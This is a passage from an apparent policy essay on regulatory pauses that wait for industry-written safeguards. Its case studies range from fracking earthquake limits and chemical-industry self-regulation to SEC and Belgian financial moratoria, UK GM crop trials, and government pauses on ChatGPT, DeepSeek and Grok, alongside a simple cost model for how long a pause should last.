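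Under the European Commission's original proposal, the duties would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, or twelve months after for AI built into products, with the dates the EU later adopted as final deadlines, according to the law firm CMS. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* pointed out that early standards could have brought the duties forward. A company that helped write the standards could therefore have shortened its own grace period.

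The fixed dates remove that incentive in principle, because slow drafting no longer gives a company extra time unless legislators postpone the duties again. A second delay seems more plausible after the first, and companies that prepared for August 2026 have learned that they could have waited.

None of this shows that anyone stalled the European standards on purpose. Tests for fairness or human oversight are difficult to write, and committees can be late even when the delay loses their members money. But a regulator can reduce the reward for delay by having its own text ready. The AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver, and firms that follow these get the same presumption of compliance. Under a pause, a fallback text would also help firms that want to sell, because a rival on the drafting committee could no longer keep them off the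 market by raising objections.

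## How regulators test the draft and make it binding

When review is lax, a firm does better to submit a weak draft, as the worked example showed. To review strictly, a regulator needs the industry's raw data and people who can repeat the analysis and notice what it leaves out. It also needs its own reasons for its pass mark, because the industry may have picked a figure to suit a different goal. Finally, it has to be able to reject the draft, which is difficult once the government has promised that the product will return.

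The experts who reviewed Britain's first fracking earthquakes did fairly well on all of this, but the limit they recommended didn't prevent a larger earthquake in 2019.

### Enforced self-regulation and management-based regulation

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described one way to combine private drafting with public review, which they called enforced self-regulation. Each firm writes rules for its own operations, and a public agency approves them or sends them back if they are too weak. The firm's compliance staff do most of the monitoring. The agency audits their work and can prosecute the firm for breaking its own rules.

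This approach suits large firms better than small ones, which can't afford a compliance department. It also requires compliance staff who can stand up to their managers, so Braithwaite wanted the head of compliance to have a legal duty to tell the agency when managers overruled them. The agency needs penalties it can make steadily harsher if persuasion fails.

Coglianese and Lazer (2003) use the broader term "management-based regulation" for rules that make firms plan how to control a risk, whether or not an agency approves the plan. A regulator could instead require particular equipment, which works best when firms are alike and their technology changes slowly. Or it could require a particular result, if it can measure that result cheaply. Requiring plans makes most sense when neither condition holds. American meat plants differ, for example, and an inspector can't see or smell most dangerous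 microbes. Since the 1990s each plant has had to identify the points where it can control contamination, set a limit for each, and correct any breach.

In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm first decides whether to pay for planning and then, once it knows what the plan involves, whether to carry it out. Sometimes the regulator only has to require the planning. A Massachusetts law makes firms plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but doesn't make them follow the plan. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified, presumably those that saved money.

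If a safeguard costs the firm more than it saves, the regulator has to enforce adoption as well as planning. But enforcing only adoption can discourage firms from planning. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million. Planning is worth $100,000 on average, so the firm will plan if that costs less. Now add a 10% chance that planning will reveal a safety measure that the regulator will force the firm to adopt, at a cost of $2 million. Even if planning is free, it now loses the firm $100,000 on average, so the firm prefers not to plan. Coglianese and Lazer think most cases require both duties.

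To enforce both, the regulator must be able to see the firm's data, judge whether the plan fits them, and check what the firm does afterwards. The US Department of Agriculture, for example, had inspectors in every meat plant it oversaw, but Congress's audit office reported in 2002 that the inspectors typically lacked the expertise to judge the plants' plans.

### The earthquakes at Preese Hall

Fracking means pumping water into shale at high pressure to crack the rock and let gas flow out. In spring 2011, Cuadrilla Resources fracked Britain's first shale-gas well, at Preese Hall near Blackpool. An earthquake of magnitude 2.3 followed on 1 April and one of magnitude 1.5 on 27 May. The Department of Energy and Climate Change (DECC) suspended all fracking for shale gas while it investigated.

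Cuadrilla commissioned five technical studies, which de Pater and Baisch (2011), in *Geomechanical Study of Bowland Shale Seismicity*, brought together. They concluded that the injected water had entered a fault already under stress and allowed it to slip. To control the risk in future, they proposed a "traffic light" based on the size of the tremors (very small ones have negative magnitudes):

- Below magnitude 0, the operator carries on as normal.
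- Between 0 and 1.7, it keeps monitoring for at least two days after the injection, until there is less than one tremor a day.
- Above 1.7, it stops pumping and releases the pressure in the well.

De Pater and Baisch derived the upper limit from the risk of damage. Using a German standard for vibration in buildings, they estimated that an earthquake needed a magnitude of at least 2.6 to cause even slight damage. Because the largest tremors tend to come after pumping stops, they subtracted 0.9, the most they estimated magnitudes could rise during that time, to get a limit of 1.7.

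DECC then asked a specialist in hydraulic fracturing and two seismologists to review the work. The seismologists' institutions, Keele University and the British Geological Survey, had put instruments near the well after the first earthquake, so the reviewers did not depend entirely on Cuadrilla for data. Green, Styles and Baptie agreed in *Preese Hall Shale Gas Fracturing Review & Recommendations for Induced Seismic Mitigation* (2012) that fracking had caused the earthquakes.

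Green and colleagues also reanalyzed the pressure tests that Cuadrilla had run before its main injections. Their estimates of the stress in the rock matched those of Cuadrilla's consultants but differed significantly from the ones Cuadrilla had used during the work. The consultants had left out one zone's test as unrepresentative, but Green and colleagues considered it valid and found signs that the zone might lie at or very near the fault.

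The main scientific disagreement was about the risk from the next wells. De Pater and Baisch thought measurable tremors were unlikely there, because the earthquakes had required a fault that was under stress, could take in a lot of water, and was brittle enough to slip suddenly. The reviewers replied that nobody had located the fault that slipped, that the area might contain many like it, and that rock deep underground is commonly under such stress. They also distrusted the consultants' computer model, which put the worst case at about magnitude 3, because it rested on so little data, but they reached the same figure from the record of earthquakes caused by British coal mining.

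### Why the reviewers chose 0.5

Green and colleagues recommended stopping at magnitude 0.5 instead of 1.7. The scale is logarithmic, so a tremor of 1.7 shakes the ground about 16 times as much as one of 0.5 at the same distance.

They had tested the consultants' limit of magnitude 1.7 against the Preese Hall record. It would have triggered no action, because the largest tremor before the magnitude 2.3 earthquake had reached only 1.4. A limit of 0.5 would have required Cuadrilla to release the pressure the day before the earthquake.

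The reviewers also had different goals. They wanted to make earthquakes that people could feel less likely, keep a wider margin against damage, and allow for the delay between a tremor and the operator's response. They accepted that a magnitude 2.6 earthquake was unlikely to damage buildings, and even called that estimate conservative. But people nearby, who now knew that fracking could cause earthquakes, would feel it.

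More measurements could not have settled whether the limit should only protect buildings or also keep residents from being frightened. Cuadrilla's consultants could estimate earthquake damage well, but their expertise gave them no special right to decide how much disturbance the neighbors should accept. A regulator that only checks the industry's calculations can miss this kind of choice.

The reviewers saw no reason to keep the product off the market. They recommended resuming cautiously, with a limit that DECC could adjust as it learned more. DECC (2012) published their report for comment in April, and some respondents objected that a limit of 0.5 was too cautious compared with those for geothermal energy, construction and quarrying. Edward Davey, the energy secretary, kept the 0.5 limit when he ended the pause on 13 December, in a statement printed in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2012).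 He said the limit might rise if experience showed that a higher one worked as well.

### The traffic-light rule in use

Under the rules that Davey announced, fracking a well involved the following steps:

1. The operator studies nearby faults, measures the normal level of tremors, and sends DECC a fracking plan.
2. It injects a small amount of water and analyzes the results before the full injection.
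3. During the injection it measures tremors in real time. Below magnitude 0 it continues, and between 0 and 0.5 it proceeds with caution.
4. At 0.5 or above it stops and releases the pressure.
5. After each stage it lets water flow back out and watches for tremors for another 24 hours.

DECC also planned to put an independent expert on site for the first few operations, to check that the operator followed the rules and interpreted its data properly.

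Cuadrilla next fracked a well in October 2018, at Preston New Road, a few kilometers from Preese Hall. Tremors had exceeded the limit several times by December, according to the consultancy Outer Limits. Each time, Cuadrilla had to stop injecting, check the well, reduce the pressure and wait at least 18 hours. The industry called for a higher limit (Alberta's was magnitude 4). The government's shale-gas commissioner, Natascha Engel, resigned in April 2019, saying the rule amounted to a ban, but the government kept the limit at 0.5.

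In August 2019 Cuadrilla fracked a second well at the site. A magnitude 1.6 tremor stopped work on 21 August. Cuadrilla resumed after the required wait, and a magnitude 2.1 tremor followed on 24 August. Two days later, while the pumps were off, a magnitude 2.9 earthquake struck. Outer Limits reported that people across the area felt it and that fracking at the site ended.

On 2 November the government announced a new moratorium for England, based on a report from the Oil and Gas Authority, by then the industry's regulator. The report found that nobody could accurately predict whether fracking would cause earthquakes or how large they would be. A later government lifted the moratorium in September 2022, and the next government restored it about five weeks later.

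### The threshold and the science

The 2019 earthquake does not show that the 0.5 limit was too high. Tremors had already passed it and stopped the work, so a lower limit might have changed little. An operator stops adding water at a red light, but the water already underground can keep spreading along a fault. The rule also let Cuadrilla restart after each pause and did not define how many red lights should end a project.

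The consultants' limit of magnitude 1.7 would have done worse. The largest tremor before the final injection was 1.6, so pumping would have been allowed to continue. The magnitude later rose by 1.3 to 2.9. The consultants had allowed for a rise of only 0.9, and the earthquake exceeded their estimated threshold for damage.

Their forecast of quiet wells was also wrong. Only three wells in the Bowland Shale, the rock formation that Cuadrilla was exploring, have been hydraulically fractured, and all three caused earthquakes that people felt, according to Kettlety (2021). Green and colleagues had been right to reject that forecast, and no earthquake has exceeded their worst case of about magnitude 3 so far. But they had expected the lower limit to make felt earthquakes unlikely. They had also thought that a detailed underground survey was useful but not essential, yet a survey in 2012 revealed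 the fault that had slipped at Preese Hall.

The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering were also optimistic. According to the British Geological Survey, they concluded in 2012 that any earthquakes from fracking would have negligible effects at the surface. In the year of the second moratorium, Clarke (2019) criticized traffic lights as retroactive and argued that forecasts based on very small tremors could work better. They may, but a method that works at one well needs testing at others before a regulator relies on it.

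The pause also held back a possible source of gas. Nantanoi (2022) calculates that a tenth of the gas in the Bowland Shale, on a middle estimate, would supply Britain for almost 50 years. Nobody knows whether companies could extract that much at a profit, partly because so few wells have tested the rock.

### Whether firms keep to rules they wrote

Even if a reviewer establishes that a safeguard would work, firms may not use it. Bithumb, for example, breached DAXA's lending guideline from the day it took effect.

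Public opinion of American chemical companies fell sharply in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes containing more than 100 management practices, and required every member to adopt it. But one of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The codes set no limits on pollution, each firm assessed its own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

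*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical firms, using federal data on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, which included years before the program began. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of production, and then checked whether members improved faster than non-members.

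King and Lenox found no evidence that Responsible Care had sped up its members' improvement. Firms that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to belong. Some may have wanted the program's reputation without doing the work, although dirtier firms also had the most to learn from it. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

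Their measure covers only part of the program's purpose. Responsible Care also dealt with accidents and emergency planning, and a plant can become safer without emitting less. Program representative Terry Yosie said in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the association had since replaced the old codes and added a security program that outsiders would verify. King later reported, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. This fits the argument for outside checks but doesn't prove that they caused the improvement.

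In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied which firms kept their promises to audit themselves. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. Short and Toffel followed industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and less likely if they had poor compliance records.

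Facilities were also more likely to follow through if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of penalties. During a pause, firms draft safeguards under just such a threat, so the pressure that produces a strong draft may also make them less willing to comply afterwards. However, firms that volunteer probably differ from those that need a threat, so the threat itself may not be the cause. Either way, regulators should plan to keep inspecting after they lift a pause.

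### The nuclear industry's institute

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They feared that another accident at any company's reactor could shut down everyone's. INPO sends teams, including staff from other utilities, to inspect each plant and rate how well it operates.

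Utilities have several reasons to take the ratings seriously. Chief executives hear at a private meeting how their plants compare with everyone else's. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO, so a utility that left would risk losing its insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also close a plant. King and Lenox note that INPO had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the commission, which then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

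Even so, INPO could take years to get results. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how INPO repeatedly criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without getting the plant's managers to fix the problems. The commission closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and the company's top executives left.

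Other industries may find INPO hard to copy. It had few members, and they used similar technology and mostly had regional monopolies, so a utility could share its mistakes without losing customers to a rival. INPO also keeps its ratings from the public, which encourages members to be frank but makes its work hard for outsiders to judge.

### Making the draft binding

If the product needs a licence, the regulator can make the safeguards a condition of it. DECC did this with fracking by refusing consent to any operator that didn't accept the new controls. This let it set the limit of 0.5 for Cuadrilla's program in Lancashire and decide later how to apply the controls elsewhere. Regulators can change conditions quickly, but firms may end up with different terms, and conditions can't cover products that don't need a licence.

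A general rule binds every firm, including those that took no part in the drafting, but it takes longer to write, and firms can challenge it in court. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that the Department of Agriculture's salmonella limits exceeded its authority because they partly measured contamination already on the meat when it reached the plant.

The regulator may also have to rewrite the industry's text. An inspector can hardly enforce a duty to use "appropriate" procedures, but Coglianese and Lazer warn that very detailed instructions remove the flexibility that justified asking firms to plan. As a compromise, the EPA's rule on chemical accidents lists the situations that a plant's written procedures must cover, from startup to emergency shutdown, but lets the firm write the procedures.

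Contracts can bind firms that the regulator has no power over. Responsible Care's codes call on members to audit their suppliers and customers, and Alibaba required safety certificates from hoverboard sellers at the CPSC's urging. But normally only the parties can enforce a contract, and they may prefer to keep doing business with each other. Competition law also limits how far a trade association can punish its members.

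An insurer can refuse to cover a firm that ignores the safeguards, or charge it more. It has good reason to check because it pays if something goes wrong. The EPA has experimented with using insurers' engineers as auditors. But an insurer cares only about the losses it covers. A company insuring a fracking site against property claims would worry about cracked walls, and might have been content with a limit of 1.7.

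## How long a pause should last and how it ends

Ending a pause is easy once the regulator has a good draft of the safeguards and a way to enforce them. It is harder to decide whether to extend the pause when the draft is unfinished and another month's work would make the product a little safer. Regulators often put off this decision. The SEC paused funds that relied on derivatives in 2010 but took more than ten years to replace the pause with a general rule, and a Belgian pause meant to last a few months was still in force in 2026.

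### The value of waiting

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that waiting can be the better choice even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Arrow and Fisher studied whether to develop a natural area, and Henry studied irreversible investments more generally. The usual method is to go ahead if the expected benefits exceed the expected costs. They found that people who use this method go ahead too often when they can't undo the decision and will know more later, because they lose the chance to use what they learn.

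Suppose a new product has an 80% chance of being worth $100 million to society and a 20% chance of doing $300 million of damage. Releasing it now is worth $20 million on average, so the usual method favors release. But if waiting a year would cost $10 million in lost benefits and reveal which kind of product it is, the regulator would release it only if it were good. Waiting would then be worth 80% of $90 million, or $72 million.

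If the regulator could withdraw a bad product after only $30 million of damage, immediate release would be worth $74 million, slightly more than waiting.

The argument for waiting a year also fails if regulators learn nothing in that time. Some facts emerge only when people use a product. Korean officials, for example, knew how many crypto borrowers faced forced liquidation because exchanges were already lending. Delay can itself do irreversible harm, as when a patient dies before a new treatment arrives.

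### A rule for the length

During a pause pending industry safeguards, firms also make the product safer, and a simple model can show how long that is worth waiting for. Releasing the product at once carries a probability *p* of a loss *H*. Each month of delay forgoes benefits of *b*. After *T* months of drafting, the probability of the loss has fallen to *p*·exp(−*kT*), where *k* measures how quickly the work reduces the risk. The total expected cost is then

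*C*(*T*) = *bT* + *pH*·exp(−*kT*)

The regulator should continue the pause as long as the expected loss is falling by more than *b* a month. At the start it falls at a rate of *kpH* a month, so if *kpH* is below *b*, no pause is worthwhile. Otherwise the best length is

*T* = (1/*k*)·ln(*kpH*/*b*)

Suppose *p* is 0.2, *H* is $500 million and *b* is $10 million. Immediate release has an expected cost of $100 million. If *k* is 0.5, the risk falls by about 39% a month and the best pause length is 2·ln 5, or about 3.2 months. The delay costs about $32 million and the remaining 4% risk has an expected cost of $20 million, for a total of about $52 million. If *k* is 0.05, the first month of drafting reduces the expected loss by only about $5 million and costs $10 million, so the regulator should not pause the product.

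| Speed of drafting (*k*) | Best length (months) | Remaining risk | Total expected cost (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 20% | 100 |
| 0.15 | 2.7 | 13% | 94 |
| 0.25 | 3.7 | 8% | 77 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 4% | 52 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2% | 33 |

A pause is therefore worthwhile only if it produces safeguards fast enough. With these figures, no drafting speed justifies a pause of more than about 3.7 months, though regulators may want to give slow drafters more time. Even when *k* is 0.5, a pause of more than about ten months is worse than releasing the product immediately with no safeguards.

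### What the calculation leaves out

In the model, all of the drafting happens because of the pause. If firms would have drafted some of the safeguards anyway, and could add them to products they had already sold, only the rest of the drafting counts as a benefit of the pause. Leakage also reduces the pause's value, since buyers who switch to an equally dangerous substitute are no safer.

When the worst outcome is a disaster from which society couldn't recover, an average is a poor guide, and a cautious regulator would wait longer than the formula suggests. The formula also leaves out what the regulator might learn about *p* and *H* while it waits, which is Arrow and Fisher's point. The value of *b* should include buyers' losses as well as firms' lost profit, but exclude sales that merely move to a rival.

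Safeguards may also arrive all at once. Suppose that a single document would cut the risk from 20% to 4%, a reduction worth $80 million, and that each month of waiting costs $10 million. The pause is worthwhile if the drafters finish within eight months. If they miss that deadline and ask for one more month, the extension would cost $10 million, and the document would still be worth $80 million. The regulator could repeat this reasoning every month for years, and each extension would look sensible even after the total cost had exceeded the document's value. To avoid this, the regulator has to lower its estimate of the drafters' speed each time they miss a date.

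### The SEC's pause on derivatives-based funds

On 25 March 2010 the SEC (2010) announced that its staff would stop considering applications for new ETFs that planned to invest heavily in derivatives. The pause covered certain actively managed funds, whose managers pick the investments, and leveraged funds, which aim for a multiple of an index's daily return. Existing ETFs could continue operating. The staff wanted to check, among other things, whether funds were respecting legal limits on leverage, whether their boards supervised derivatives properly, and whether their prospectuses explained the risks. The pause would last until the staff finished this review, for which the SEC gave no end date.

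In spring 2009 Andrew Donohue, who ran the SEC division that oversees funds, asked the American Bar Association to form a task force on funds' use of derivatives, according to JD Supra (2010). But he did not ask the sponsors of the paused funds to propose terms for launching them.

In December 2012 SEC staff started considering actively managed ETFs again if the sponsor made two promises. According to the Center for Financial Stability's *SEC to Resume Exemptive Orders for ETFs Using Derivatives*, the sponsor had to promise that the fund's board would periodically review and approve its use of derivatives and how its adviser managed the risks, and that the fund's disclosures would follow existing rules and guidance. Sponsors could probably have promised this in 2010, in which case the SEC achieved very little by keeping their funds off the market for two years and nine months.

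New sponsors of leveraged funds waited much longer. The SEC asked for comments on derivatives in 2011, proposed a rule in 2015, proposed a different one in 2019, and adopted it on 28 October 2020, ten years and seven months after the pause began. The rule requires funds that use derivatives heavily to run a risk-management program and keep their estimated losses within a limit, usually twice those of a comparable portfolio. It also lets new sponsors launch leveraged ETFs within that limit without an individual exemption.

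Investors could buy leveraged ETFs throughout those ten years. ProShares and Direxion, the main sponsors, already had exemptions and could add new funds under them. They therefore had little reason to want the pause to end, although they knew the most about running such funds. The SEC had no deadline, and the firms that lost most from the delay had not yet entered the market.

### Belgium's moratorium on complex structured products

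In 2011 Belgium's financial regulator, the Financial Services and Markets Authority (FSMA), asked firms to stop selling particularly complex structured products to ordinary investors. Structured products pay a return calculated by a formula from something else, such as a share index. The FSMA already had the legal power to restrict such products. According to its *General questions on the purpose of the moratorium*, it chose a voluntary pause because firms could adopt one quickly while it consulted on a regulation. Its chairman wanted the consultation to take place "with due serenity", the trade publication Structured Retail Products reported.

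A new product is "particularly complex", and so off limits, if it fails any of four tests:

- Investors can easily get information on whatever the return depends on. Listed shares pass, but hedge funds and credit default swaps don't.
- The strategy is not too complicated. It fails if, for example, investors bear more of a fall in value than they gain from a rise, or a high initial yield serves as bait.
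- The formula for the return uses no more than three mechanisms, not counting those that only benefit the investor.
- The seller discloses all costs, names the issuer and publishes the product's market value at least every quarter.

The pause began on 1 August 2011. Three days earlier, every significant bank and insurer that distributed structured products had signed up to it, according to FSMA's *Moratorium on the distribution of particularly complex structured products* (2011). The consultation closed on 15 October, and the FSMA expected a draft regulation by the end of the year. The pause would end when the regulation took effect.

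That regulation has never replaced the pause. About 55 firms were still signatories on 6 March 2026, according to FSMA's *Lijst van de distributeurs die vrijwillig zijn toegetreden tot het moratorium* (2026). They include the Belgian banks KBC, Belfius and BNP Paribas Fortis, the insurers AG and Ethias, and foreign banks such as Deutsche Bank and ABN AMRO. More than half have opted out of the pause for clients who keep at least €500,000 with them. The EU's broader investor-protection law, MiFID II, did not end the pause either, as the Belgian banking federation Febelfin told customers.

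In practice, the pause has become a product approval system. A firm that needs approval can expect the FSMA's answer within five working days of supplying the necessary information. The FSMA rejected 46 products in 2014, Structured Retail Products reported in *Belgium's watchdog banned 46 products in 2014 under moratorium*. The FSMA examined 35 products with new features in 2019 and rejected 10, according to Structured Retail Products. It rejected 5 of 16 in 2022, Structured Retail Products reported in *FSMA bans five products, targets crypto investments*, and none in 2023.

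Firms have probably learned what the FSMA will accept, though interest rates also explain some of the change in what they sell. In 2024 more than 98% of the money put into structured products bought a right to full repayment at maturity, according to the FSMA's *Market trends and supervision of banking products* (2025). The FSMA says this continues a trend in line with the moratorium's aim, but also that higher rates since 2022 made such products possible again. The market has survived, and sales across all types of client reached a record €3.11 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Structured Retail Products' *Belgian sales exceed €3 billion mark for the first time*.

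In Risk.net's *Belgian regulator defends structured products moratorium*, a senior FSMA official called the pause a success achieved without legislation. He admitted that products based on some kinds of asset had disappeared, but said he had seen no evidence that investors were buying equally complex products in another legal form.

Tom Van Dyck, a lawyer in Brussels, had objected as early as 2012 in GlobalCapital's *SFOA* that the firms had given regulators a "blank check", because a voluntary ban with no end date left the regulators no incentive to write final rules. He added that firms might get different guidance on similar products, and that Belgians could still buy some of the missing products on foreign exchanges. His prediction about the final rules has held for more than thirteen years. Quick decisions under four published tests may still serve investors as well as a regulation would.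 But the firms agreed to a temporary measure, and only the FSMA could meet the condition for ending it.

### Britain's wait for the farm-scale trials

Britain tied the end of its pause on genetically modified (GM) crops to an experiment. In November 1999 the government and the Supply Chain Initiative on Modified Agricultural Crops (SCIMAC), an industry body, agreed that nobody would grow the crops commercially until large trials were complete. Scientists had engineered the crops to survive weedkillers that destroy almost every other plant. The worry was that fields with fewer weeds would provide less food for insects and birds.

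SCIMAC also wrote a code of practice for growing the crops, the closest equivalent to a safeguards draft. But the end of the pause depended on the trials, which independent researchers ran under a government-appointed scientific committee.

Researchers used about 60 fields each for beet, maize and spring-sown oilseed rape, according to a press release in GMWatch's *GM crops harmful to wildlife / Farm Scale Evaluations published* (2003). Farmers planted half of each field with a conventional variety and managed it as usual. They planted the other half with the GM crop and sprayed it with the weedkiller it tolerated. Because the two halves shared a field, differences in soil, weather and farming skill affected both about equally. Researchers then regularly counted weeds, insects and other wildlife, according to Times Higher Education's *New report questions scientific validity of UK GM crop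 trials* (2003).

The results came out on 16 October 2003:

| Crop | Effect of the GM version on wildlife |
|---|---|
| Beet | Worse than conventional |
| Spring oilseed rape | Worse than conventional |
| Maize | Better than conventional for many groups |

The GM crop trials compared ways of controlling weeds, and their results on that were fairly clear. CORDIS's *Largest ever GM crop trials deliver inconclusive results* nevertheless took the mixed results to mean that the trials had failed to show whether GM technology was good or bad for the environment. GM maize did better largely because most farmers treated conventional maize with atrazine, a weedkiller so effective that it left even less for wildlife. The EU decided to withdraw atrazine at about the time the results appeared, which made the comparison look out of date. A 2004 reanalysis found that GM maize would still have an advantage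 without atrazine, though a smaller one.

The campaign group GMWatch also complained that each trial lasted only a year, that nobody measured yields, and that farmers followed the companies' advice on spraying the GM crops. If that advice made the GM crops look better than they would in ordinary use, it weakens the finding on maize but strengthens the ones on beet and rape, which did badly anyway.

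In January 2004 no GM crop, including the maize, had all the approvals required for commercial cultivation in Britain, according to a government release on SeedQuest. In March the government rejected the beet and rape, as managed in the trials. It agreed in principle to Bayer's maize, Chardon LL, on condition that farmers grew it as they had in the trials and that Bayer supplied more evidence on wildlife once farmers stopped using atrazine. Three weeks later Bayer gave up, saying that the conditions and the open-ended timetable made the five-year-old variety uneconomic.

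The formula assumes that the product is worth as much after the pause as before it. Plant breeders keep bringing out better varieties, so a seed can lose most of its value in a few years. Supermarkets had also taken GM ingredients out of their own-brand food. The trials gave the government a clear answer on wildlife, but they couldn't bring those customers back or show whether anyone would buy the maize.

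### Pauses with experiments

In *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016), the legal scholar Matthew Wansley proposes letting American agencies impose moratoria on risky new technologies while they organize experiments on the dangers and how to reduce them. Agencies need a lot of evidence to justify a rule, he argues, so they put off regulating new technologies whose effects are uncertain. By the time they have the evidence, the young industry has consolidated and gained enough political influence to resist. A moratorium would protect the public during the research and keep the industry from becoming entrenched before the agency can act. Wansley applies the idea to fracking, e-cigarettes and self-driving cars.

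Wansley worries that a regulator will act too late without a pause, but Van Dyck, in criticizing Belgium, thinks a pause leaves the regulator with no reason to finish. The SEC's and FSMA's records support Van Dyck. The British trials suggest that experiments can get a regulator to finish, because the trials had a budget, a set number of fields and growing seasons, and an independent committee. By August 2003 officials had also arranged for a scientific journal to publish the results and for the government's advisers to review them, so it would have been embarrassing for ministers to do nothing afterwards.

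*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law review article, argues that rapid technological change often does not call for equally rapid lawmaking. If existing law on negligence or fraud can deal with a new product, a pause delays the product for little benefit. That objection is weakest where the harm is irreversible, because a court can award damages only after the harm has happened.

Herzog and Parson, writing about a moratorium on climate engineering, distinguish moratoria that manage a risk from those that help parties bargain, and argue that the two need different conditions for ending. A regulator can use an experiment to find out whether a risk has fallen far enough to end a pause. But an experiment can't settle how firms and officials should divide the cost of a safeguard, so a deadline may work better when the pause is meant to help them bargain.

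### Expiry dates

A pause with no fixed expiry date can last for years because nobody decides to end it. Britain's FCA has to replace its emergency rules within twelve months or let the product back on the market, and in the cases described earlier it met the deadline. The SEC and FSMA had no deadline. Neither did the aviation regulators who barred lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft, and that bar is still in force.

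But an expiry date can also remove the firms' reason to draft safeguards. In the earlier worked example, a firm lost $15 million a month and could adopt safeguards for $60 million. Suppose a good draft would end the pause after four months. If the pause would otherwise last a year, the draft saves the firm eight months of lost sales, or $120 million. If the pause would expire after six months anyway, the draft saves only $30 million, so the firm does better to wait.

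The regulator can avoid this by announcing that its own strict rules will take effect when the pause expires. Firms then know that the product will return, and they can draft something better if they dislike the terms. The regulator must finish its rules in time, but writing them also prepares it to judge the industry's draft.

The end date should also leave time to gather the evidence the regulator needs. A one-year limit would have ended the British pause before the trials had produced usable results. If the regulator needs only a guideline, as in Korea's seventeen-day pause, a few months should be plenty.

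The official end of a pause may also change little at first. After the deepwater drilling moratorium ended, companies waited four and a half months for the first permit to drill the kind of well it had covered. If a product needs a license, the expiry date of the pause should therefore come with a deadline for deciding on applications.

### Staged lifting

A regulator can also lift a pause in stages, by product, customer or quantity. The SEC let actively managed funds apply again years before it let new leveraged funds do so, and Belgian firms are allowed to sell complex products to wealthy clients. The best reason to lift a pause in stages is to produce evidence, but neither arrangement seems to have been designed to do that.

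In the earlier model with *k* at 0.5, the best pause had an expected cost of $52 million. Suppose the regulator instead allows 10% of normal sales from the first day, and the possible loss is proportional to sales. The early sales have an expected loss of $10 million. If the drafters learn nothing from them, the total expected cost rises to about $57 million. If real-world data double the speed of drafting, the total falls to about $40 million.

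Before it lets in the first customers, the regulator should decide what it wants to learn and require firms to report it. Admitting customers in stages works badly if the first few sales can cause the whole loss, as with an organism that spreads by itself. Wealthy clients may also be a poor test group, since they can absorb losses that would ruin the people the pause is meant to protect.

### Renewal with reasons

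A short, renewable pause often makes more sense than a long fixed one, because nobody can know at the start how fast drafters will work. The European Securities and Markets Authority had to renew its binary-options ban every three months. It used the first renewal to exempt some lower-risk options, including certain ones that ran for at least 90 days and came with a full prospectus. An open-ended ban would have given it less reason to look for such exceptions.

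Before renewing a pause, the regulator should have to publish what it has learned since the last decision, what work remains, who is doing it, and how the expected finish date compares with the one it gave last time. If that date slips by three months every three months, the drafters are no closer to finishing, and the regulator should switch to its own rules or lift the pause. A regulator can still fill a renewal notice with standard phrases, so it helps if someone other than the staff running the pause decides whether to renew it.

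Firms that join a voluntary pause can also insist on a fixed term. In 2011 the Belgian banks could have signed up for twelve months instead of agreeing to wait for a regulation that only the FSMA could write. The FSMA would then have had to explain in the summer of 2012 why it still had no regulation, and ask the banks to sign again.

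## Pauses governments have placed on AI products

Governments' pauses on AI products have been far shorter than Belgium's pause on structured products. None of those described here lasted more than about ten weeks. Each formal measure named one company's products, so the company could negotiate for itself without industry-wide coordination, and it had a strong incentive to settle quickly.

### Early cases over privacy and content

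On 30 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, used an emergency power under EU privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT there. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. Within two weeks the Garante listed what OpenAI had to do by the end of April. OpenAI offered a fuller privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of one's data in training, and a page where users confirmed their age. It said it couldn't yet correct false statements that ChatGPT made about people, but would erase such information on request. The Garante let the service return on 28 April and left a proper age-verification system for later.

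South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, recommended a pause rather than ordering one. The Chinese developer DeepSeek acknowledged that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law, and it stopped new downloads of its app on 15 February 2025. People who already had the app could keep using it, and DeepSeek remained available through web browsers. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent prompts to another Chinese company without users' consent. DeepSeek ended those transfers, published a privacy policy in Korean, and resumed downloads on 28 April.

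In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia used their powers over online services to block Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent notices to xAI and its social network X, but found their replies inadequate because the companies relied mainly on users to report bad images. X then restricted Grok's editing of photographs of real people. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X confirmed that it had added safeguards. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, on condition that X kept to the measures it had listed in a letter.

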